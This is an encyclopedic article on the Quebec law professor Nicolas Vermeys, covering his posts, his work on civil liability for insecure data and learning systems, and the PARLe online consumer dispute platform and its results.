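# Nicolas Vermeys: career, collaborators and writings on law and technology

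## Training, university posts and public offices

Nicolas W. Vermeys is a law professor at the Université de Montréal who studies how digital technology changes legal rules and the work of the courts. He directs the university's Centre de recherche en droit public (CRDP), a public law research centre, and is associate director of its Cyberjustice Laboratory, which studies and builds technology for the justice system. Cyberjustice means both the use of digital technology to settle disputes and run courts and the study of its effects.

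His other long-standing subject is information security. Artificial intelligence came later. The contributor notes to the 2016 collection *eAccess to Justice* don't list it among his research interests, but by November 2019 JusticIA, a research group he belonged to, listed it first in its profile *Nicolas Vermeys*.

### Degrees and professional qualifications

Vermeys earned a bachelor's (LL.B., listed in a mediators' directory under *Nicolas Vermeys*), a master's (LL.M.) and a doctorate (LL.D.) in law, all at the Université de Montréal. His published profiles don't give years for these degrees. The earliest firm date in his career is 2001, when he became editor-in-chief of *Lex Electronica*, the CRDP's free online law journal. He ran it until 2003 and later sat on its scientific panel. In the CRDP's annual report for 2023 (CRDP, 2024), Vermeys counts himself among the researchers who worked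 at the centre as students and returned after becoming professors at a partner university.

According to Slaw's *About Nicolas Vermeys*, he belongs to the Quebec Bar, the professional order that licenses lawyers in the province. He is also a Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP). The international association (ISC)² grants this certificate to people who pass an examination covering the whole field of information security and have several years of paid work in it. Few law professors have one, and it is relevant to his subject because the legal question of whether a company protected its data with reasonable care depends on technical facts.

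His early books deal with questions closely related to that one. *Virus informatiques* (2006) covers who is liable for the damage a computer virus does. Visciano (2008) reviewed it for the law journal *Les Cahiers de droit* in *Nicolas W. Vermeys, Virus informatiques*. His 2010 book aims to establish how well a prudent business must protect the confidential information it holds, according to the publisher's description in Thomson Reuters' *Responsabilité civile et sécurité informationnelle*. He published a guide to suing over unlawful acts on the internet in 2011 and a book on the Civil Code and new technologies in 2015.

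### Posts at the Faculty of Law

Vermeys was on the Université de Montréal's Faculty of Law by 2011–12. SOQUIJ, the public corporation that publishes Quebec's court decisions, introduced him in that year's annual report as a new board member from the faculty. He was an associate professor ("professeur agrégé") in November 2019, and ACT Project's *Nicolas Vermeys* still gave that rank in July 2022. By June 2023 he was a full professor ("professeur titulaire"), the title he uses in *Réflexion sur l’effectivité de l’obligation de divulgation d’incidents de sécurité* (Vermeys, 2023). If the ACT profile was up to date, he was promoted between those two dates.

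Vermeys first taught e-commerce and information security. In 2016 he was co-director of the university's master's programme in e-commerce, which the law faculty offered with the business school HEC Montréal and the university's computer science department. He was also advising the law firm Legault Joly Thiffault. By November 2019 he had become associate dean for the administration of programmes. Neither his 2016 biography nor his December 2024 profile lists that post, so he took it up after the first and had probably left it before the second.

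In autumn 2019 he taught what JusticIA called "the first course dedicated to artificial intelligence and law", presumably meaning the first at the faculty. The course was officially titled *Droit des technologies de l'information avancé* (advanced information technology law). The Laboratory's summer school of June 2026 had the same title and covered topics from copyright to police algorithms. Vermeys's session, on the afternoon of 12 June, was a simulated trial in mixed reality. It combined virtual reality with the Laboratory's courtroom software, which lets people in the room present evidence, open the electronic court file and share annotations during the hearing.

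### The CRDP

The CRDP goes back to 1962, when Paul Gérin-Lajoie, the Quebec minister in charge of education, asked for a legal research group at the Université de Montréal. In the 1980s its members worked with colleagues at McGill University on how state law and other systems of rules interact, and around 2000 they began to work with Université Laval too. This work led to what they call the Montreal School. It is a form of legal pluralism, the view that the state is not the only source of law. The school opposes legal positivism, which in its usual form counts as law only what recognised institutions have laid down. McGill and Laval are now formal partners, and the members present the CRDP as a centre for Quebec as a whole.

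Vermeys became director in 2022. In his message in the report for 2023, he mentions a change of director the year before and describes 2023 as his first full year in charge. He was still director in December 2024, when odr.info's *Nicolas Vermeys* listed the post, and in June 2026, according to the summer school's course outline.

For 2023 he reported 41 full researchers and 45 collaborators. The full researchers were supervising 146 doctoral students, 116 master's students and 7 postdoctoral researchers, and the centre counted 215 publications and 273 conferences, talks and round tables. Its core budget for 2023–24 was $306,000, of which about $190,000 paid the staff. Research grants brought in far more, between roughly $2.2 million and $5.2 million a year over the preceding decade. The director therefore has little money to hand out and leads a loose group of scholars who win their own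 funding. As director, he sits on the governing board with the dean of law, the university's vice-rector for research and representatives of the federal and Quebec justice departments. He also sits on the scientific council, which meets twice a year to consider the direction of the research.

That research has three branches: the values people attach to justice, the institutions that deliver it, and how people practise it day to day. The digitisation of the courts falls mainly under institutions, along with class actions, arbitration and mediation.

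### Karim Benyekhlef and the Laboratory

Karim Benyekhlef, who founded the Laboratory in 2010, has taught law at the Université de Montréal since 1989. He works on constitutional and international law, legal theory and the law of technology. The university seconded him to the CRDP in 1990, and he directed it from 2006 to 2014, a post Vermeys now holds. Benyekhlef also created *Lex Electronica*, the journal Vermeys edited at the start of his career and the first French-language law journal to appear online. Before founding the Laboratory, Benyekhlef ran several internet platforms for settling disputes, beginning with CyberTribunal, which Slaw dates to 1998.

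The Laboratory grew out of an old complaint that going to court costs too much and takes too long. In *Cyberjustice et intelligence artificielle*, the summer school's course outline, Benyekhlef (2026) describes the Laboratory's question as how information technology can better serve access to law and justice. He writes that governments have spent heavily on computerising their courts, but progress is very uneven, and cost and delay still keep most people from effective access to a judge. He concludes that going digital requires legal and social study as well as technical work. The Laboratory's researchers therefore model and rethink court procedures, while its developers write software, including the dispute platform PARLe and JusticeBot, a tool that guides members of the public to legal information. Benyekhlef counts nearly fifty researchers from about twenty universities and research centres,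 and some forty partners, including courts, bar associations and ministries. The Fonds de recherche du Québec's *For a more accessible and innovative justice system* also puts his team at about fifty.

The CRDP and the Laboratory have separate directors but share people and projects. Benyekhlef and Vermeys both sit on the CRDP's scientific council. In his report for 2023, Vermeys treats the Laboratory's work as part of the centre's record. He includes the international forum on online dispute resolution that the Laboratory organised that year, and he lists AJC, known in English as ACT, among the centre's main projects. ACT is a programme on using cyberjustice tools to give the people involved in court cases more autonomy. Vermeys co-directed it in 2019 and headed one of its sub-projects by 2022. He also won two research grants in early 2021, one from the foundation of the Quebec Bar and one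 from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council.

He and Benyekhlef have published together since the Laboratory's first year. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Publications Nicolas Vermeys* includes their 2010 article introducing the new laboratory to readers of the magazine *Droit Montréal* and their 2011 Spanish-language chapter on good practice in court technology. Two more of their chapters, from 2010 and 2012, were still required reading at the 2026 summer school.

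### Who directs the Laboratory

Benyekhlef does, and Vermeys is his associate director. The point needs some care because the Laboratory's website gives Vermeys two different titles. On its researchers page, as it stood in June 2026, the Cyberjustice Laboratory lists Benyekhlef as "Director" and Vermeys as "Co-Director". In a news item of 30 March 2026 about a television report on JusticeBot, the Cyberjustice Laboratory calls Vermeys "directeur adjoint", the French title behind "associate director". (English-language pages sometimes turn it into "assistant director".)

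The news item is more reliable than the researchers page, which is years out of date in places and still lists Vincent Gautrais, another professor of technology law, as head of the CRDP and Vermeys as an associate professor. Another news item, of 2 March 2026, names Benyekhlef as director. The latest evidence is the outline for the course of 8 to 13 June 2026, which lists Benyekhlef as the Laboratory's founder and its director since 2010, and Vermeys as "directeur adjoint". Some of the outline seems to be reused, since it describes Vermeys's session in the past tense before he had given it. But it is consistent with the March news item, and there is no sign of a handover.

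Vermeys has held the post since at least 2014. An undated joint profile in Slaw, a Canadian online legal magazine, calls him associate director, and it must date from that year or earlier because it describes Benyekhlef as still running the CRDP.

### Boards and work for government

Outside the university, Vermeys has mostly served bodies that bring legal information to the public or advise the state on technology. He joined the board of SOQUIJ during 2011–12. By 2016 he was also on the boards of the Canadian Centre for Court Technology and of Éducaloi, a non-profit organisation that explains the law in plain language. He was still on the SOQUIJ and Éducaloi boards in November 2019. His December 2024 profile mentions neither, but this is weak evidence that he had left, since the profile is short and also omits *Lex Electronica*.

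In 2019 the Quebec minister responsible for government digital transformation named Vermeys to a new advisory committee on cybersecurity. The minister chaired its first meeting on 12 November, which specialists from fourteen public, scientific and industrial organisations attended. According to JusticIA's *Nomination of Nicolas Vermeys as a member of the Cybersecurity Advisory Committee* (2019), they had already discussed the resilience of government systems and the difficulty of training and attracting skilled staff. The committee was set up to help the government with information security, the protection of personal data and the move to digital services. The body of the announcement calls it a committee on "cyberjustice", probably by mistake, since the title and agenda both concern cybersecurity.

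Quebec's justice ministry has also asked him for studies. While Stéphanie Vallée was minister, between 2014 and 2018, he worked on one about the legal problems of managing court information. In the ministry's *Réalisation d'une étude qui appuie la transformation technologique de la justice*, Vermeys praises it for studying those problems before deploying any technology.

In March 2023 the ministry commissioned another study, on updating the province's 2001 statute on information technology, which among other things determines when an electronic document has the same legal value as a paper one. Gautrais, Trudel and Vermeys (2023) delivered their final report, *LCCJTI+*, that November. They state at the outset that the views are theirs alone and do not bind the ministry. Pierre Trudel taught information law for more than forty years and is now an emeritus professor at the CRDP.

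## Civil liability for insecure data and autonomous machines

Since his 2003 master's thesis, which became the book *Virus informatiques*, Vermeys has studied who must pay when technology causes harm. He usually looks to the general rules of the Civil Code of Quebec, the subject of his 2015 book *Droit codifié et nouvelles technologies*. He thinks those rules work for insecure data but is much less sure that they work for machines that learn and act on their own. He stays with the existing law for such machines partly because he distrusts the alternatives.

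### Fault, damage and causation

In Quebec, civil liability, the duty to compensate someone for harm, starts from article 1457 of the Code. The article requires everyone to follow the rules of conduct that circumstances, usage or law impose on them, so as not to injure others. A person who is "endowed with reason" and fails in this duty must repair the resulting injury, whether bodily, moral or material. Vermeys's case against treating robots as persons depends on the words about reason. The victim must prove a fault, damage, and a causal link between them.

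A defendant is at fault if he broke a specific law or did something that a reasonable, prudent and diligent person would have avoided. When Vermeys (2004) applied these rules to computer viruses in *Computer "Insecurity" and Viral Attacks*, no Quebec court had yet heard such a case. No law forbade security flaws as such, so fault depended on the reasonable person standard. Statutes do require businesses to protect the information they hold, but according to Thomson Reuters's description of his 2010 book, they demand only "reasonable", "adequate" or "sufficient" measures and don't prescribe particular technologies. A judge must therefore still decide what a reasonable person would have done.

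### How much care is enough

The 2004 article opens with SQL Slammer, a worm that briefly shut down networks in Asia, Europe and the Americas and disrupted flights and cash machines. Microsoft had offered a free patch for the flaw the worm exploited, but some users hadn't installed it. Many lawyers wanted to make companies liable for this kind of neglect. Vermeys thought the first step was to work out what liability the ordinary rules already create.

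Requiring a company to use "reasonable means" to secure its systems does not settle how much testing is enough, since no amount can guarantee that a system is free of viruses. If 90% of system administrators use a certain technology or a better one, then using it is arguably reasonable. Vermeys accepts such industry practice as evidence but not as the test, because companies would then only need to keep up with their competitors. He cites the Supreme Court of Canada, which has held that a defendant who follows industry norms can still be liable, since an industry writes those norms for itself. The consumers who bear the losses often have no say in them.

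Adopting a technical standard therefore helps a company's case but does not decide it. The office of Canada's privacy commissioner took a similar view in its 2019 findings on the credit bureau Equifax, which had adopted two well-known security standards but implemented them badly.

To get past custom, Vermeys turns to cost. On a view he takes from other authors, an administrator should use every reasonably accessible technology that he knows or should know about. A technology is reasonably accessible if it costs less than the probable damage:

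cost of the precaution < estimated damage × probability of the damage

Suppose a breach would cause $2 million of damage and has a 2% chance of happening in a given year. The probable damage is $40,000 a year, so under the rule the company should pay $15,000 a year for a protective tool but not $60,000. The rule should count only the harm that the tool prevents, however, and a tool that halves the risk prevents $20,000 of probable damage a year.

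Vermeys expects that a court would ask five questions:

1. Is a suitable technology generally available?
2. Can the defendant reasonably afford it?
3. Does the industry make at least limited use of it for this purpose?
4. Is the precaution so imperative that safety demands this technology?
5. Did its absence directly cause the injury?

If the answers are yes, he thinks a court would most probably find fault. The list is a little untidy, since the fifth question is about causation rather than fault. The third is hard to reconcile with a passage he quotes from American case law, according to which some precautions are so imperative that a company can't excuse itself by showing that nobody takes them. A precaution that nobody takes would fail the third question. Presumably he means the fourth to override it in extreme cases.

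His 2010 book, *Responsabilité civile et sécurité informationnelle*, recasts the duty as one to reduce risks to the confidentiality, integrity (accuracy and completeness) and availability of information. Nobody can promise absolute security, so this is what civil lawyers call an obligation of means, which requires the company to take reasonable steps but not to guarantee the result. Vermeys describes it as an enhanced obligation, under which the company has to prove that it took all reasonable measures once a customer shows that a breach harmed him. This is a large practical change from the 2004 article, which left the proof of fault to the victim, and it makes sense because the company knows what it did and the customer doesn't. The Cyberjustice Laboratory also lists a chapter by Vermeys on an economic model for defining the duty, so he seems to have taken up the cost test more than once.

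### A firm loses its customers' files

In a hypothetical case, intruders break into an online shop's system through a flaw for which the software's maker issued a free patch six months earlier, and they copy names, addresses and card numbers. Someone then misuses a customer's card, and the customer sues the shop.

The shop's fault is easy to establish because the patch existed, cost almost nothing and was in wide use. A written security policy wouldn't excuse the shop, though a judge would probably be more sympathetic to a company that had taken security seriously. The shop might win if it had hired a professional auditor who didn't find the flaw, because Vermeys thinks it could then argue that the flaw was unforeseeable. Even then, it may have to pay if the auditor was careless, because article 1463 makes a principal liable for the fault of its agent (the shop could then recover the money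 from the auditor). The shop could also rely on a contract clause limiting its liability. The Code allows such clauses for material loss but not for bodily or moral harm, and the shop must prove that the customer knew of the clause when they made the contract.

Damage is easy to prove here because the customer lost money. If the intruders had erased files instead, damage would be open to dispute, since some American judges held in earlier cases that losing data isn't damage because the disk still works. More recent American decisions don't follow them, and Vermeys doubts that Quebec courts would.

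The customer will have most trouble proving causation. Vermeys points out in his 2023 article on breach notification that dozens or even hundreds of companies hold the same person's information, and several may suffer breaches in the same period. Late discovery makes causation even harder to prove. The intrusion at the retailer TJX, which affected about 45 million card users, began in July 2005, but the company didn't find it until December 2006.

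Article 1480 may help the victim of a data breach a little. It makes each person liable for the whole injury when several people commit separate faults, any of which may have caused it, and nobody can tell which one did. In 2004 Vermeys applied the article to a computer that receives the same virus from two sources. A breach victim could try it against two careless companies, but would first have to learn that both had suffered a breach.

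Since 22 September 2022, Quebec businesses must notify both the province's access-to-information commission and the people concerned when a breach of personal information creates a risk of serious injury. Prompt notice also helps the shop, because under article 1479 it owes nothing for any worsening of the harm that the customer could have avoided, for instance by cancelling the card.

Vermeys suspects that few companies comply. About thirty reported a breach in roughly the first two months, or one every two days. He compares this with an estimate of 1,945 incidents a day and concludes that one company in 3,890 obeyed the law. For the estimate, he took a survey in which 80.7% of Canadian companies had suffered a cyberattack and applied that rate to all 879,767 businesses in Quebec. He calls the calculation very approximate. It isn't usable as a compliance rate, because many attacks expose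 no personal information and the survey firm describes its country figures as anecdotal.

His other reasons are better. A company that discovers a breach months late may see little point in telling anyone, and the commission had received only a quarter of the extra money it said it needed. The fines, which reach $25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, weren't due to take effect until September 2023, so his article covers how companies behaved before they faced them.

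He is wary of simply requiring more notices, though, because people who receive too many stop paying attention and companies judge the risk inconsistently. One pharmacy reported a wet, disintegrating box of medicine because the courier might have seen customers' details. He leans towards Alberta's system, in which a company notifies only the commissioner, who can then order it to tell the victims. But victims may hear later under this system, and a few days matter when a card number has been stolen.

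### When a learning system causes the harm

Customer data can also be exposed without an intruder. For example, a learning system that a shop uses to answer customers' questions might send one customer's file to another, who misuses it, even though no employee instructed the system to send it. Vermeys (2018), in *La responsabilité civile du fait des agents autonomes*, calls such a system an autonomous agent, meaning one that determines its own actions and internal state without anyone else's intervention. He thinks that a robot vacuum cleaner raises no new legal question, but that some systems using deep learning do.

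The customer may now be unable to identify an obvious human fault. But an autonomous agent isn't a person, so in law it is a thing. Under article 1465, the custodian of a thing must repair the injury caused by its "autonomous act" unless he proves that he committed no fault.

Legal scholars have traditionally taken "autonomous" in article 1465 to mean that the thing moved by itself, which fits a driverless car but not a chatbot. Vermeys replies that playing an active part in causing the harm can be enough, and that the movement requirement comes from judges and scholars, not from the article's wording. Since a law can cover later inventions if its purpose and wording allow, he concludes that the article can apply to software as well.

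It is harder to identify the custodian, meaning whoever has the power to supervise, direct and control the thing, perhaps including its inner workings. Neither the shop nor the developer is an obvious candidate. The shop can't see the code, which the developer probably keeps as a trade secret, and the developer doesn't control what the system learns after the code is written. Vermeys adds that even if the shop is a custodian, it could escape liability fairly easily, because a reasonably prudent person can't be expected to master a neural network.

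This last step seems hasty. A prudent shop doesn't need to understand neural networks to know that it shouldn't give an unpredictable system free access to customers' files. In 2004 Vermeys himself cited failure to supervise employees and failure to warn of defects as possible faults, and a judge could easily add to these a failure to test or restrict a system. The shop would then have to show that it took reasonable precautions, much as it does after an ordinary breach.

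The customer could instead sue whoever made, distributed or supplied the system. Under articles 1468 and 1469, they are liable if the product has a safety defect, meaning it isn't as safe as people can normally expect. Bad design or insufficient warning of the risks can be a defect.

It is hard to establish who is responsible for a defect in a learning system. In one of Vermeys's examples, a car doesn't stop at a junction. The brakes may have failed, the programmer may have left out the stop function, the database may have contained nothing like the scene, or someone may have put a sticker on the stop sign. A mechanic can find a broken bolt, but even the programmer may be unable to explain what a deep-learning system did. A court would struggle to divide liability among the programmer, the people who trained the system and the owner of the data. Vermeys notes that Article 1480 doesn't solve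 this, because the victim must still show a separate fault by each of them.

In 2016 internet trolls bombarded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, with offensive messages, and within a day it was posting racist ones. Vermeys argues that the algorithm was defective even though it had worked perfectly, because its programmers had let strangers influence its behaviour so directly. He considers corrupting the data a system learns from to be an attack on its security, just as altering its code would be.

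Under article 1473, a maker escapes liability if nobody could have known of the defect, given the state of knowledge when it made or supplied the product. In 2018 Vermeys thought this was a particular problem for victims because deep learning was so new. The problem shrinks as knowledge grows; after Tay, for example, a developer can hardly argue that nobody knew hostile users could corrupt a chatbot.

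### Existing law or new rules

Vermeys concludes that, for now, the rules on things apply to autonomous agents but sometimes fit them badly. Whether Quebec needs new rules depends on how badly the current ones fit and whether legislators could write better ones.

Vermeys discusses at length a draft resolution on civil law rules for robotics from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. It starts from the idea that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it can be treated as a tool in someone else's hands. Victims would have to prove only damage and a causal link. The committee also suggested requiring manufacturers to buy insurance for the autonomous robots they make, and creating a status of "electronic person" for at least the most sophisticated robots, which would have to repair the harm they cause. Strict liability and insurance would help with the weakness Vermeys finds in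 the present law, because a victim who can't explain what went wrong inside the system could still get compensation.

Vermeys rejects legal personhood for robots. Under article 1457, liability depends on reason rather than intelligence, and he doesn't think that beating champions at Go or *Jeopardy!* shows that a system has reason. He agrees with Nathalie Nevejans, who wrote a study for the same committee and called the question of robot personhood as useless as it is incongruous. He adds that robots own nothing to pay with, though he accepts that insurance or a compensation fund could fill the gap.

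The argument from reason would also rule out legal personhood for companies, which have no minds of their own but which the law treats as persons because this is useful. A better argument for his conclusion is that nobody gains anything from calling the robot a person if insurance pays the victim.

The American legal scholar Lawrence Solum raises a different objection, that if machines became conscious, refusing them personhood would resemble slave owners' refusal to give slaves constitutional rights. Vermeys replies that this relies on a romanticised picture of the machine, closer to Pinocchio or Frankenstein's monster. His reply may be fair about the systems of 2018, but it doesn't answer Solum's argument, which is about conscious machines.

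Vermeys is more open to a special liability regime, but he worries about legislating too quickly. The District of Columbia placed liability for a self-driving car's accident on the person in the control seat who is ready to take over. He reads this wording as a ban on cars without a steering wheel or pedals. He also notes that several provisions of Quebec's 2001 statute on information technology, which he later helped to review, have gone unused or concern obsolete technology.

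If Quebec does legislate, Vermeys finds the rules on animals a useful model. Under article 1466, the owner of an animal must pay for the injury it causes, even if it has strayed or is in someone else's care. Anyone using the animal is liable along with the owner, and taking care is no defence. Vermeys suggests replacing "animal" with "algorithm". Someone who buys Amazon's Echo speaker owns the speaker but not Alexa, the software inside it, so Amazon would pay for any harm Alexa causes. He thinks this is consistent with putting liability on whoever can best limit the risk. For open-source software he follows Nevejans, who would generally hold liable whoever built the application that caused the harm.

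He writes that article 1465 would probably lead to a similar result. But he also writes that a custodian can escape liability under article 1465 by proving that he committed no fault, while an owner can't under article 1466. This difference could decide the case for the shop's customer. If the shop is the custodian and shows that it tested and restricted the system properly, the customer gets nothing from it under article 1465. Under article 1466, the animal rule, the developer is liable as owner and the shop is liable with it as user, however careful they were.

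## Online dispute resolution as a public service

A customer may not pursue a good claim against a shop because the sum is too small to justify going to court. Vermeys thinks the state should offer such customers online dispute resolution (ODR), in which the parties settle their dispute on an internet platform by negotiation, mediation or a decision. He has argued for this mostly with Benyekhlef, in a column they started in 2012. In *Publicly Funded Consumer ODR Is Now a Reality in Quebec* (Slaw, 2017), they argue that consumer ODR can succeed only with public funding and a clear incentive for retailers to take part.

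### From CyberTribunal to PARLe

Benyekhlef's CyberTribunal offered mediation and arbitration. According to Slaw's *About Karim Benyekhlef and Nicolas Vermeys*, he also directed ECODIR, a service for European consumers, and worked with American colleagues on eResolution, which handled internet domain name disputes between 1999 and 2002.

On ECODIR, a consumer filled in one form about the problem and another proposing a settlement. The merchant received an email inviting a reply, and a mediator could step in if the two didn't agree. Consumers liked the system, but Lesley Caplin, who studied the project for a 2004 master's thesis, found that many merchants ignored the email, since they faced no consequences for doing so. Benyekhlef and Vermeys blamed the business model rather than the technology, so the Laboratory kept ECODIR's basic design when it began work on PARLe in 2010 with money from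 the Quebec government.

But PARLe's place in the legal system was new. In *L’émergence et l’évolution des tribunaux virtuels au Canada* (2020), Vermeys and Maria-Fernanda Acevedo Lanas, then PARLe's chief clerk, describe it as a set of tools that courts and public bodies can build into their own procedures, whereas the earlier platforms were private alternatives to the courts.

By 2015 Benyekhlef and Vermeys thought that private ODR was struggling. Its leading example was eBay, whose platform settled some 60 million disputes a year. In *The End of ODR* (Slaw, 2015), they point out that eBay had recently moved from negotiation and mediation to a money-back guarantee, which works more like a bank reversing a card payment. Meanwhile, public bodies were adopting the technology.

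They also saw an opportunity for ODR in Quebec's new Code of Civil Procedure. Article 1 requires parties to consider private ways of settling before going to court, and article 26 calls for the use of suitable technology whenever possible. In *ODR to Become the Norm in Quebec?* (Slaw, 2015), they suggest that someone who refuses to try ODR before suing may be going against the legislature's intent. This reading seems strained, because article 1 leaves the choice of process to mutual agreement, and they concede that legislators may not have written article 26 with ODR in mind and that the Code sets no clear penalty for refusing.

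### A complaint on PARLe

Suppose a refrigerator breaks down after eighteen months and the retailer won't repair it. The customer contacts the Office de la protection du consommateur (the Office), Quebec's consumer protection agency. An agent checks that the dispute is purely civil, that the retailer takes part in PARLe and that the customer can use a computer or knows someone who can help. If so, the customer gets an access code. The Office screens cases to keep out baseless claims and to stop customers from filling in forms for a retailer that will never answer.

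She then opens a file. On one form she selects the problem from options such as defective goods, and on another she selects what she wants, such as a full or partial refund. She can upload the invoice, or a recording if the machine makes a noise that is hard to describe. The retailer receives an email and can accept her proposal, make a counter-offer or refuse to take part. If it refuses, the system automatically files a complaint with the Office, which may investigate. The two sides don't have to be online at the same time, so she can answer in the evening and the retailer during office hours.

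Under the pilot's rules, either side can ask for a mediator once each has made an offer, and the platform brings one in after 20 working days if neither has asked. The mediators are lawyers or notaries. The Office de la protection du consommateur offered them $165 per file, whatever the outcome, in its late 2022 *Avis d’appel d’intérêt pour la constitution d’une banque de médiateurs civils accrédités*. A mediator can read the earlier offers, write to the parties together or separately, upload relevant case law and propose terms. In an example from Vermeys and Acevedo Lanas, a consumer wants $100 back, the merchant offers $50 and the mediator suggests $75. If both accept, the platform produces a document recording their settlement, which is a contract under the Civil Code.

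If mediation fails, nobody on the platform decides the case. The Office sends the customer an information kit with the relevant legislation and a form for a demand letter. The customer can then sue, normally in the small claims division of the Court of Québec. The law would have allowed a decision stage, but the Office, the Laboratory and the justice ministry chose to leave it out.

### Who has used PARLe, and with what results

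The pilot opened in late 2016. The 2017 column dates the launch to 7 October, but the Office puts it in November, and 7 November is the date given in slides hosted by GREDICC, a consumer law research group at the Université du Québec à Montréal. The Office made the platform permanent in January 2021 under the name Parle consommation. By November 2024 more than 250 merchants were using it, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *La facture* (2024).

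Almost every published figure comes from the Office de la protection du consommateur, which runs the platform, or from the Laboratory, which built it. The most detailed recent figures are in the Office's *Sondage de satisfaction auprès des usagers des services* (2025). The Office invited 2,349 consumers whose files had closed in the year to March 2025, and 383 replied. *Régler un litige avec un commerçant d'autos facilement, rapidement et gratuitement*, the Office's announcement of a partnership with car dealers, gives another annual count.

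| Period | Source | Cases | Settlement rate | Average time | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to end of 2016 | Slaw | A few hundred | Almost 70% | Not given | Not given |
| 2017–18 | Office de la protection du consommateur | 784 settlements | Not given | 29 working days | Not given |
| Launch to 2020 | Vermeys and Acevedo Lanas | Over 7,800 referrals | Over 70% of opened files | Not given | 91.7% (January 2019) |
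| Launch to a later, undated count | Fonds de recherche du Québec | 8,823 referrals | 70% | About 22 days | 91% |
| The year before the car dealers' partnership | Office de la protection du consommateur | Over 2,100 | Not given | Not given | 89% |
| November 2024 | Cyberjustice Laboratory, citing the Office | Not given | 76%; 56% for cars | Not given | Not given |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | Office de la protection du consommateur | 383 survey replies | 71% | Not given | 8.2 out of 10 |

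The settlement rate has stayed at about 70% for years, and according to the 2020 article, 45% of all opened files settled without a mediator. But the settlement rate covers only opened files, so it leaves out people who received a code and never used it, people whose merchant had not joined, and people whom the agent judged unable to use the platform.

None of these figures comes with a comparison group, so they don't show how many of the disputes would have settled anyway. The closest comparison is in the 2025 survey. Among callers to the Office's help line who had a problem with a merchant, 58% had resolved it at least partly, as had 66% of those who used an information kit. The Office warns against comparing these services, because Parle consommation mostly handles disputes about appliances and furniture, while people who use the kits tend to have disputes about cars and home renovations.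 Still, the numbers suggest that many consumers settle without the platform, and that well under 70% of disputes settle because of it.

Vermeys and Acevedo Lanas infer from the high satisfaction rate that even people who didn't settle felt they had access to justice and probably won't sue. The first inference is plausible, since more people were satisfied than settled. The second needs evidence about what the people who didn't settle did next, and some may have given up. In the 2025 survey, 39% of the dissatisfied users had reached an agreement, so settling didn't guarantee satisfaction either.

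Other bodies have adopted the technology too. Ontario's Condominium Authority Tribunal, whose launch Slaw covered in *Ontario's First Online Tribunal* (2017), runs on PARLe and has added the decision stage that Quebec left out. The French mediation service Medicys also uses PARLe. Quebec's workplace standards and safety board (CNESST) ran a pilot in which, according to the Fonds de recherche du Québec, 86.3% of employees and employers (presumably of those invited) agreed to take part. The fund also reports that the time from a mediator's appointment to the end of the case fell by 11%, though other changes at the board could explain this. It repeats the Laboratory's estimate that PARLe is twelve times more cost-efficient than traditional mediation, but doesn't give the calculation.

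### Public or private provision

A private platform has to recover its costs, and Vermeys and Acevedo Lanas think every way of doing so is flawed. By the Office's figures, a case on PARLe costs about $150, less than a tenth of the average claim of about $2,000. If the parties split that cost, people with smaller claims may not bother. Making the loser pay would put off even more of them, and a mediation has no loser. If the merchant pays, it can pick the platform, which then has a reason to favour merchants because it depends on their fees. They cite the National Arbitration Forum, an American provider that in 2009 agreed with Minnesota's attorney general to stop handling consumer arbitrations.

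In the pilot, the Office and the Laboratory shared the running costs and the justice ministry paid the mediators, so the parties to a dispute didn't pay for the service. This is a good answer to the funding problem, but it wouldn't by itself have saved ECODIR, where merchants didn't reply. Vermeys attributes eBay's success to its power to expel sellers, and the Office has a similar kind of power. It approached 20 companies likely to attract many complaints, and 17 joined, largely for their image. The press coverage was so good that competitors complained of being left out, and membership rose to 146 within months. A platform apparently needs leverage over merchants, and a consumer agency, unlike most private mediators, has it.

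That hold can keep later buyers from learning about a faulty product. Each year the Office publishes a list of the companies that draw the most complaints, but it doesn't count a settled dispute as a complaint. A retailer can therefore sell the same faulty refrigerator to a hundred people, settle with each of them and stay off the list. Before PARLe existed, the Canadian legal scholar Trevor Farrow raised a broader form of this worry in *Public Justice, Private Dispute Resolution and Democracy* (2008), which documents how civil disputes were moving into private processes even inside courts and tribunals. Public funding doesn't resolve this worry, because the negotiations stay confidential and no judge states what the law requires.

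A retailer might also doubt that the Office is neutral, since its job is to protect consumers and a refusal to negotiate can lead to an investigation. The Office responds in its *Critères d’adhésion et de maintien de la participation d’un commerçant* (2022) that registration is entirely voluntary. But when the Laboratory reported on the platform in November 2024, almost all new-car dealers were due to be required to use it from January 2025, through a trade association that represents over 90% of them. They will be a harder test of the platform than the first 17 companies, which volunteered, and the settlement rate for cars was already 20 points below the average.

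In 2019 Vermeys moderated a seminar on these questions with his colleague Valentin Callipel. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's announcement, *An Open Discussion on Online Dispute Resolution (ODR) as a Public Service* (2019), lists careful planning and constant monitoring as conditions of success. Vermeys and Roberge (2019) are more confident in *ODR as a Public Service*, concluding that PARLe, the Ontario tribunal and British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal have all shown how public ODR can increase people's sense of justice. That conclusion looks early, at least for PARLe, because Jean-François Roberge was still studying whether it does this for its users, in a case study the Cyberjustice Laboratory dates to 2018–2021.

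### People who can't use the platform

When Ontario consulted the public in 2015 about disputing traffic fines online, critics asked what would happen to people without a computer. Benyekhlef and Vermeys replied in *ODR and the Digital Divide Scarecrow* (Slaw, 2015) that the existing courts exclude far more people. Almost 87% of Canadians had internet access, but a third had no driver's licence, 42% of adults had low literacy skills and over 60% of litigants had no lawyer. They added that nobody proposes banning written pleadings because some people can't read them, and that a friend who can drive someone to court can also help them fill in a form.

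The comparison with the courts is fair, but some people with internet access may still be unable to state a claim on a screen. Someone who struggles to read a court document will often struggle with an online form as well. The columnists acknowledge that access is lower in poor and isolated communities. In the same column, they write that a system that denied even 1% of citizens a trial to which they had a right would be cause for concern. By that standard, 13% without internet access is a serious problem where the online route is the only one.

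PARLe is voluntary. The courts stay open, and since January 2019 consumers have been able to name someone to help them or act for them. The platform can also reach people who couldn't get to a courthouse. Many users told the Cyberjustice Laboratory that their working hours would have kept them out of court, and the Laboratory's *PARLe* (2020) reports 49 agreements in roughly the first month after 12 March 2020, when Quebec had closed non-essential businesses. Vermeys's reply therefore works for a voluntary service but gets weaker as governments make ODR compulsory. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) similarly asks states to offer voluntary ODR while recognising that internet access is unequal.

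Human help seems to matter even on a platform that works well. Chaire Lexum's *Survey finds British Columbia’s Civil Resolution Tribunal improves access to justice* also covers the difficulties that users reported. It recommends guides to take people through the process, and that clinic and pro bono lawyers be able to represent them.

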